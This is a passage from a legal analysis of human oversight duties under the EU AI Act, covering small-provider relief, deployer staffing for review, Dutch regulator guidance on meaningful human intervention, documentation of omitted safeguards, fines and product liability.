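| Simplified quality management, Article 63 | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | None; Article 14 expressly still applies |
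| Simplified technical documentation, Article 11(1) | SMEs and small mid-caps | A shorter description of the same measures |
| Priority access to the EU-level sandbox, a supervised test environment, Article 57(3a) | SMEs and small mid-caps | A chance to test oversight before sale |

*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the transport technology network ERTICO, also lists capped fines for smaller companies. The cap limits what a smaller company pays for a breach, but the breach is still unlawful.

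### Could a small provider still rely on its size?

A small company might find some support in the preamble to the Omnibus, where the European Parliament and Council mention "a need for proportionality in the implementation" of the Act. It could argue that "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) should be read in light of that need. But the passage is about administrative burden, and in it Parliament and the Council call for extending existing relief to small mid-caps while safeguarding the Act's level of protection. That could justify a shorter form, which reduces administrative burden, but not leaving out a warning display, because that would reduce protection.

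The legislator also had a good opportunity to relax Article 14 for small firms but did not take it. ACT, an industry group, reports in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) that it told policymakers its members considered the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. It welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of these concerns. The Omnibus amends Articles 11 and 17 in favour of smaller firms but leaves Article 14 unchanged. Legislative silence is often weak evidence of intent, but it is stronger here because helping small firms was one of the purposes of the amendments.

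One practical reason for this approach is that a provider's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. A start-up with five employees might sell a CV-screening tool to 300 employers that each receive 2,000 applications a year. The tool would then affect 600,000 applications a year, far more than a tool that a large manufacturer builds for its own recruitment. A wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much whether the tool came from a start-up or a larger company.

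A small provider can reduce its costs by offering a less ambitious product. If it cannot afford to build and test the controls for a tool that sends out rejections, it can sell one that only suggests the order in which to read applications. The provider defines the intended purpose, and a tool with less autonomy needs less oversight. Its advertising must then not promise automatic rejections, because sales materials also help determine the intended purpose.

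Article 14(3)(b) allows a provider to rely on measures carried out by its customers only if those measures are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Suppose a company sells scan-reading software to small clinics, most of which employ a single radiologist. If the company instructed them to have two radiologists read every scan, hardly any could do so. Because the clinics lack staff, the company has to build more protection into the software or sell it only to hospitals that can supervise it.

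### What Article 26 requires of deployers

Articles 17 and 63 concern providers. Deployers' main duties are in Article 26, which has no exception for small organisations and which the Omnibus did not amend. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, even the smallest deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The task determines what is "necessary". If a recruiter has to understand confidence scores to spot a doubtful ranking, the employer must teach them how, even if it has no training budget.

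The Omnibus relaxed Article 4, the general duty on AI literacy, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. This change does not extend to the people who oversee a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) separately requires them to have the competence and training they need.

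Small deployers may find these duties easier than they expect, since review work depends mainly on the number of decisions. A bakery with 12 employees that receives 40 job applications a year could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than seven hours. At the same pace, a recruitment agency of the same size that handles 40,000 applications would need more than 6,600 hours, or about four full-time posts. The agency cannot use its small size to justify doing only as much oversight as the bakery.

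The Act sets no minimum number of overseers, apart from the two-person check for remote biometric identification. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an employer can use one full-time reviewer or two part-time ones, and its own staff or a contractor. But if that freedom covers only how to carry out a measure, as Wojdyło argues, the employer cannot choose an arrangement that leaves nobody time to do what the instructions require.

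### Does "support" include enough time?

*Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, confirms that deployers must ensure their overseers have support as well as competence, training and authority. The Act does not define "support". It could mean technical help or a supervisor's backing, but it could also include time to do the job.

A deployer could use the drafting history to argue against the broader meaning. In 2023, Parliament proposed that overseers should have "the necessary resources" to ensure effective supervision. Working time is an obvious resource, but the final Act omits this wording. Parliament's version of Article 14 also used the phrase "necessary support and authority", which suggests that it distinguished support from resources. A deployer could conclude that the negotiators kept the modest duty to provide support but dropped the more expensive duty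 to provide resources.

That conclusion is possible but not compelling, because the negotiators may have thought one broad word was enough or wanted to avoid a dispute about how large a budget had to be. The rest of Article 26(2) also makes little sense if support excludes time. A welfare official may be well trained and have full authority to reverse a refusal, but this doesn't help an applicant if the official has no time to open the file. The better reading is that necessary support includes enough time to use the competence and authority that the deployer must provide.

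Many cases can be decided without settling what "support" means. If the instructions require an official to compare each proposed refusal with the applicant's documents, an office that allows only enough time to click "confirm" is not following them and so breaches Article 26(1), even if "support" means only a telephone helpline. The meaning matters more when the instructions are vague, for example if they just call for "human review".

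Providers could prevent some of these disputes by stating how long reviews took when they tested the system. The Act requires the instructions to specify the computing and hardware resources a system needs, but not the staff time needed for review. A hospital could therefore learn which graphics card to buy without learning that radiologists needed four minutes per scan to notice the software's errors. Hospitals should ask providers for the review time before signing a contract.

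### What privacy regulators say about workload

So far, regulators have dealt with time pressure mainly under the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The restriction does not apply if a person contributes meaningfully to the decision, so privacy authorities have had to consider when human involvement is real. European guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

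The most detailed discussion of workload is in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft for public consultation. The authority considers human intervention less meaningful the less time a reviewer has. It sets no ideal number of minutes because that depends on context. Instead, it recommends examining the whole process to ensure reviewers have enough time. It also warns that a culture of efficiency can undermine the review, for instance through daily quotas or commercial targets.

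The draft includes questions for organisations to examine their own practice. They cover how much time reviewers usually have, whether that suits the kind of decision, how many cases they assess on an average day, and whether they must reach a minimum number. A minimum is especially problematic if every override requires a report, because an official who has fallen behind then has a strong incentive to accept the machine's proposal.

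One of the draft's examples is people who moderate content that an algorithm has flagged on a large social network. Research quoted there describes poorly paid workers with only a few seconds for each item, and concludes that they seem to be employed partly to suggest human control where there is very little. Welfare offices and hospitals work under very different conditions, but they too can end up with a person whose main function is to make an automated decision look human.

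Overload can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority observes that reviewers may hesitate to contradict an algorithm if they fear punishment for mistakes. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), its summary of responses to the draft, reports that several respondents asked how to keep responsibility for the entire decision-making process from falling on the reviewer. Under the AI Act, the deployer must assign and support overseers. A manager who gives an official more files than they can review therefore cannot meet the organisation's duty by making that official sign for each one.

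The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists requirements that include manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring through measures such as override rates. An override rate of 1% could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody reads the files. Comparing similar cases under different conditions makes the rate more informative. If officials overturn 8% of refusals when they have 15 minutes for each file but only 2% when they have six, they are probably missing errors because they have less time.

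### The Dutch tax administration

In August 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority applied these ideas to the tax administration. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) examined more than 100 tools the tax administration uses to select cases, such as tax returns, for extra attention. The tax administration reported that people intervened in the process for more than three quarters of the tools and that nobody did for almost 15%. The authority did not accept intervention alone as sufficient and told the tax administration to assess whether it was also meaningful.

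It explained that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder an employee so much that a decision may count as solely automated even though the employee was involved. A shortage of time is therefore no defence under the GDPR, and it can bring the decision under the restriction on solely automated decisions that the human review was supposed to avoid. In that case, the office needs a legal basis for automated decision-making and suitable safeguards.

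The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) summarised the criticism in its response. One of three serious concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did.

Capacity did influence how the Dutch Data Protection Authority proceeded. It acknowledged that it was asking the tax administration for a great deal of work, accepted that the work might need to be done in phases, and suggested starting with the risk of discrimination. It also left transparency towards taxpayers out of the request, partly because of the work involved. It gave the administration until 1 December 2025 to submit a plan. An overstretched office can cite this as an example of a regulator allowing time for improvements, but the authority did not lower the standard that must eventually be met.

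The case has limited value as a precedent for Article 14. Most of the tools were apparently rules written by people, and only a few used machine learning to choose or weight the criteria. The GDPR also applies a different test, which is whether a decision is solely automated. If the human part of a decision fails, the GDPR may still allow the decision under an exception. The AI Act does not let the deployer of a high-risk system declare it fully automated and carry on without oversight.

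### An office with more cases than it can read

This example, with invented figures, shows what a deployer can do about a staff shortage. A welfare office uses a high-risk system to assess 1,000 benefit applications a week, and the system proposes to refuse 300 of them. The instructions require an official to read each of these 300 files before the refusal takes effect. The office has assigned one official, who can spend 30 hours a week on the task.

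The office could use a test from the Dutch draft, in which officials decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority proposes this to check whether there is enough room for human judgement, but the office could also use it to measure how long the work takes. Suppose officials need 15 minutes to review a proposed refusal properly and 25 minutes to decide a case without the system. The official can then properly review 120 of the 300 files. Reviewing all 300 would leave only six minutes for each.

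| Option | Consequence in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hire or reassign staff | 45 more hours of review a week, about €75,000 a year at €32 an hour | Money and time to find people |
| Slow down | 120 reviews a week, with another 180 files left waiting each week | Applicants wait longer |
| Narrow the use | The system handles only some types of benefit, and caseworkers decide the other 180 cases in 75 hours | Needs more staff time than reviewing them |
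| Stop using the system | Caseworkers decide all 1,000 applications in about 417 hours a week | Loses the system's benefits entirely |

Hiring is the most direct solution and, in this example, the cheapest one that clears all the files. The office may also get the same result by moving employees from less urgent work, a choice that Article 26(3) leaves to it. If the system saved several caseworkers' posts, the office can hardly call one and a half posts for reviewers unaffordable. Those wages are part of the cost of using the system, and the office should have counted them when it bought the system.

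Slowing down suits a temporary peak in cases, for example after a factory closure. It fails as a permanent arrangement because after ten weeks 1,800 people would be waiting, and one official would need 15 weeks to clear that backlog even if no new cases arrived. Waiting can seriously harm someone who needs the money for rent. If national law allows provisional payments, the office could make them until an official has read the file, and it would then bear more of the cost of its staff shortage.

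Narrowing the system's use helps only if it removes more work than it creates. Here, returning 180 refusals to caseworkers takes more time than reviewing the system's proposals, so it makes sense only if the office has caseworkers to spare. It might work better to use the system only to check whether applications are complete, which may save time without producing refusals that someone has to review. The office would have to make sure that this use still matches the system's intended purpose.

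The office may want the official to skim every file in six minutes, or to read only the 120 most doubtful ones and let the other refusals take effect. Neither option complies with the instructions if they require a proper reading of each file. But 15 minutes is not a legal minimum, so if a test shows that officials catch just as many errors in six minutes with a better display, the office has solved the problem without hiring anyone. It could also ask the provider to revise the instructions, but the provider would then have to ensure that the reduced review is still effective oversight.

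### An excuse or a reason to stop?

A lasting staff shortage is a stronger reason for the office to change or stop its use of the system than to leave out the review. Oversight is needed because of the risk to applicants, which does not fall when an official resigns. Accepting the shortage as an excuse would also reward bad planning, since an office could weaken its own duty by leaving posts vacant.

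Article 26(5) expressly requires a deployer to suspend use of a system when it has reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights of the kind described in Article 79. This duty does not cover every understaffed office. If the official follows the instructions and still cannot recognise wrongful refusals, the office may have to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority. If the official has no time to follow the instructions, the office itself is breaching Article 26(1). If it cannot end that breach by finding more staff or reducing the workload, it must stop using the system for those cases.

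A sudden absence is different from a permanent shortage, because an office whose only trained official falls ill on Monday cannot be expected to hire a replacement by Tuesday. EU law sometimes excuses failures caused by abnormal and unforeseeable events that no amount of care could have prevented. But staff illness is generally foreseeable, and the office can usually avoid a breach by holding back the refusals until a colleague takes over. Even a very small organisation should therefore decide in advance who can replace its overseer and when it will pause the system.

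An exception is easiest to sympathise with when stopping use of the system would also hurt people. Suppose a rural clinic has one radiologist, who can read 50 scans a day, but 80 patients need a scan read. For the other 30, software with little supervision may be better than no diagnosis, but that does not justify letting it clear them without a human reading. The clinic could use the software to identify the most urgent scans, have its radiologist read those first, and send the rest to a hospital with spare capacity.

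If no other hospital can help, the clinic faces a conflict between prompt care and effective oversight. Article 26 does not let it suspend the oversight duty to resolve that conflict. A regulator could still consider the patients' interests when deciding how quickly the clinic must change its practice, much as the Dutch authority let the tax administration work in phases. The clinic would have a better case if, in the meantime, it limited the software to patients who could not otherwise get a timely diagnosis, told them that no radiologist had yet read their scans, and arranged for one to do so as soon as possible.

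## How must the omission of a measure be justified, and who checks it?

The AI Act requires a provider to document the oversight measures its system needs, but does not expressly require it to explain every measure it leaves out. The provider still needs such an explanation, because without one it can hardly show that the remaining measures are enough. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including CV-screening tools, the provider itself checks compliance before sale. Authorities and courts usually see its reasoning only later, often after something has gone wrong.

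### What the provider must record

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The file must show authorities and notified bodies (outside bodies that certify products) that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the contents. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes that they include an assessment of the human oversight measures. The annex refers to the measures "needed" under Article 14, so a provider might argue that a measure it left out was not needed and does not belong in the file.

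Another entry in Annex IV, point 2(b), weakens that argument. It requires the provider to explain its key design choices and describe any trade-offs in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the requirements. A supplier that chose a simpler warning display because the better one cost €150,000 more has made such a trade-off. Because the entry covers technical solutions, it applies more clearly to a display than to an instruction about how many people a deployer should assign.

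The provider must also document its risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of standard EN 18228, calls the resulting records a "risk management file". The Act does not use the term, but such a file is the natural place to explain why a measure was not worth adopting. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, so later readers may know nothing about the original discussion.

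Deployers have lighter duties. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score credit applicants, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out the oversight measures. A private employer using a CV-screening tool does not have to make this assessment, but would be wise to record why it considers its staffing sufficient.

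### What a sound justification contains

The Act does not provide a form for justifying an omission, but its provisions suggest most of what a justification would contain. The table below applies them to the invented CV-screening example, in which the system wrongly rejects 800 of 20,000 applicants a year and recruiters recognise half of the errors they see. The provider has decided not to require a review of every rejection. Instead, it specifies in its instructions a review of the 5,000 least certain rejections and a random 1,000 of the others.

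| Element | Basis in the Act | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Articles 9(2) and 14(2) | Wrongful rejections, possibly concentrated among applicants with foreign degrees |
| Alternatives considered | Annex IV, point 2(b), on trade-offs | Full review; review of uncertain cases only; retraining the model |
| Evidence of effect | Annex IV, point 2(g), on dated and signed test reports | A trial with planted errors, including the time recruiters had for each file |
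| Cost | None | €24,000 a year instead of €80,000, paid by the employer |
| Residual risk | Article 9(5) | About 550 uncorrected errors a year, 150 more than with full review |
| Date for review | Article 9(2), on regular review | After six months, or earlier if the model changes |

The alternatives deserve the most attention, because a provider that compares full review only with no review can make the expensive option look absurd, although there are several cheaper ones in between. The provider should cover the safeguards that competitors use, that official guidance recommends or that its own engineers proposed, but it does not have to discuss every conceivable one.

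No provision requires a cost figure, so a provider needs one only if it relies on cost to justify omitting a measure. In that case, it should state who pays, where the estimate comes from and how far the estimate could be wrong. The residual risk should appear next to the cost, because a manager who sees only the €56,000 saving may not realise that omitting the measure means about 150 more people are wrongly rejected.

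Even a complete record does not make an omission lawful if the remaining oversight is ineffective.

The recorded reason must also be the real one. The AI Act makes it a separate breach for a provider to give an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A provider that rejected a display because of its price therefore takes a considerable risk if it gives the authority a different reason.

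### Guidance and standards on choosing measures

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a detailed, non-binding guide to human oversight, which predates the Omnibus. The agency usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even if there are many. It is wary of arrangements in which people can only intervene afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its examples, a doctor confirms every dose that a smart insulin pump proposes, and an official examines applications for family aid one by one.

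In the CV-screening example, this recommendation would mean full review, which would cost €80,000 a year. A provider may depart from the recommendation because it is stricter than Article 14, but should expect a Spanish authority to ask why.

AESIA's guide contains no criterion for cost. It lists 32 documents that can help providers and deployers compile their technical documentation, including an explanation of how much autonomy the system has and how to stop it. None of the 32 is a record of measures that the company considered and rejected, so a company could complete the list without revealing that it had saved money on oversight.

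The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, now numbered EN 18229-3. EN 18229-1 was originally meant to cover human oversight as well as logging and transparency, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. The version of EN 18229-1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the standards bodies submitted for comment in May, covers only logging. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft of EN 18229-3 in August and accepted comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

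The table of contents from DIN includes sections on selecting and documenting measures, overload, testing for automation bias, and limits on the residual risk where deployers carry out the measures. One section covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, but no heading mentions cost. This matches the wording of Article 14 but is only weak evidence, because a clause on selecting measures could still address cost.

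CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the acceptable levels for them to decide. The draft applies to organisations of any size. It is not intended for managing the risks that an organisation itself faces, so a provider that follows it cannot count its own lost revenue as one of the risks to be managed. The draft also describes the state of the art as generally accepted good practice.

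Neither draft provides a presumption of compliance yet. The standards bodies decided in 2025 to speed up development by allowing an AI standard to skip the formal vote if the consultation on the draft had a positive result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then leave any comments for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, its first edition may leave known objections unresolved.

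The Commission's draft guidelines on classification do not set a level of oversight. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not affect the classification. A company therefore cannot take its system out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer and then save on the reviewer's time.

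### Who checks before sale?

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, so nobody outside the company has to read its reasons for omitting a measure. The provider verifies its quality management, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

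Biometric systems are an exception. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the system. As long as no cited standard covers human oversight, these providers can hardly rely on self-assessment.

Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law. If scan-reading software already needs assessment by a notified body as a medical device, the same body also examines whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and must carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. This is a real check on a weak justification, although the manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

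### Correction orders and fines

After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities take over the checking. They can demand the technical documentation and the data used to train and test the system, and in limited circumstances the source code. Anyone who believes a company has breached the Act can complain to them, so a rejected applicant could prompt an investigation without knowing how the tool works. If an equality body cannot tell from the documentation whether a system discriminates, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

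If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if product law sets a shorter period. Few providers could redesign and test an interface that quickly, so a provider that saved money on the design may have to take the product off the market in the meantime. Under Article 82, the authority can also require measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so a provider may have to change its system even if its justification for omitting a measure satisfies the law.

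Providers that breach their duties, including human oversight, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to deployers that breach Article 26. For supplying misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could therefore be fined at most €120,000 for inadequate oversight, less than the €150,000 it might have saved by not building a better interface. The threat of having its system withdrawn from the market may deter such a company more than the fine.

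When setting a fine, authorities must consider the company's size and turnover, which may help a small provider. But they may also count financial gains and avoided losses against the company, including money saved by leaving out a safeguard. They also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful justification can reduce the fine even if it does not excuse the breach. Member states decide whether and to what extent public bodies can face fines, so in some countries a welfare office might receive only an order to change its practice.

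### What a court may ask

People who suffer harm can also sue. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to transpose it. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed would normally have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive eases the burden of proof.

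A court must presume a defect if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, inadequate oversight tools could trigger this presumption, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. The patient would usually still have to show that the radiologist would have found the tumour with a better display.

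If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The manufacturer could therefore have to disclose a memo in which management rejected the better display because of its price.

The directive does not list cost as a defence. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this does not help a supplier that knew about the problem and found the solution too expensive. At most, cost could matter when the court decides how much safety people were entitled to expect.

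The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a wrongly rejected applicant would have to rely on equality law or on national liability rules, where fault usually matters. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove. In a case about fault, the written justification is important evidence of what the company knew and which alternatives it considered.

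### The difficulty of testing oversight

All these reviewers have to find out whether the remaining oversight works. Langer and colleagues give examples of questions an auditor's checklist might contain, such as whether the overseer has learned about overreliance and received adequate training. A recruiter who approves every result without reading it could still meet both criteria. Questions about the overseer's skills or maximum working time would help a little, but such a list could go on indefinitely.

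In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. This measures directly whether oversight works, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one setting may not apply in another. The company may also have to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. It would also make sense to require a test when a company omits a measure because of its cost, since the company is claiming that the cheaper arrangement is good enough.

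AESIA describes a cheaper kind of test. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. For example, the insulin pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise and correct it. Once the provider has built this mode, all its customers can use it. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm someone. This restriction may make the results too favourable, because people who expect errors are likely to look more carefully.

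Logs from normal use can help correct for this. The agency wants the system to record both the proposed output and the person's final decision. An authority could then compare how often doctors changed a dose during the test with how often they did so in practice.

Some harms are hard to test in either way because nobody knows the right answer. An employer, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, whereas later examinations can often show whether a scan contained a tumour. Fairness also has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy them all at once, so a provider that cites a fairness test to justify weaker oversight should explain why it chose the definition it tested.

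The lack of concrete standards leaves small companies unsure what to do and lets almost any arrangement pass as compliant. Langer and colleagues warn that a company can justify any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible option. An authority should therefore give more weight to a dated record from before the decision than to an explanation the company writes for the investigation.

### Judging a decision in hindsight

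Hindsight can also be unfair to providers. After an accident, people tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand (hindsight bias) and to judge decisions by their results (outcome bias). Suppose a provider tests its display thoroughly, but a year later the software fails on images from a new type of scanner and a patient dies. A judge who knows this may think the danger was obvious. Companies that expect such judgments may buy excessive safeguards or abandon useful products.

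The Münster law professor who reads a cost-benefit test into Article 9 proposes applying the business judgment rule, a company law doctrine that originated in the United States. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess a management decision if the managers acted in good faith, on sufficient information and in the company's interest. Authorities and courts would likewise examine how an AI provider reached its decision rather than judge the decision by its outcome. A provider that chose only the measurements that made its system look safe would not be acting in good faith. To show that it was well informed, the provider would need detailed documentation and an organisation in which the relevant facts reached the people who decided.

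He acknowledges that the business judgment rule concerns a company's own affairs and does not normally cover legal duties that protect outsiders. He still considers the comparison valid because managers face similar uncertainty in both situations and judges can assess a procedure more easily than a technical forecast.

The difference matters more than he allows. Shareholders bear most of the loss when a business decision goes wrong, but they also stood to gain from the risk. A supplier that saves €150,000 on an interface keeps the money while patients bear the risk of additional errors. Lenient review would therefore protect the cost estimates that most need checking. A company can sincerely believe a figure that suits it, such as a high estimate of the time each review takes, and a court that checked only for good faith might accept it.

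A more limited version of the proposal is easier to defend. Authorities should consider what the provider could have known at the time when judging whether a risk was foreseeable, but they should check the provider's cost estimates against outside evidence, such as suppliers' quotes or timed reviews. The provider's past reasoning can affect whether it deserves a fine, but should not affect whether the system needs correcting now. Under the Product Liability Directive, good faith is no defence because liability does not depend on fault.

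Providers can make this kind of review easier by recording what they expect to happen. In the example, the provider expects recruiters to correct about 125 errors in the first six months. If they correct only 60, the original decision may still have been reasonable, but the provider can no longer use that decision to justify keeping the cheaper arrangement.
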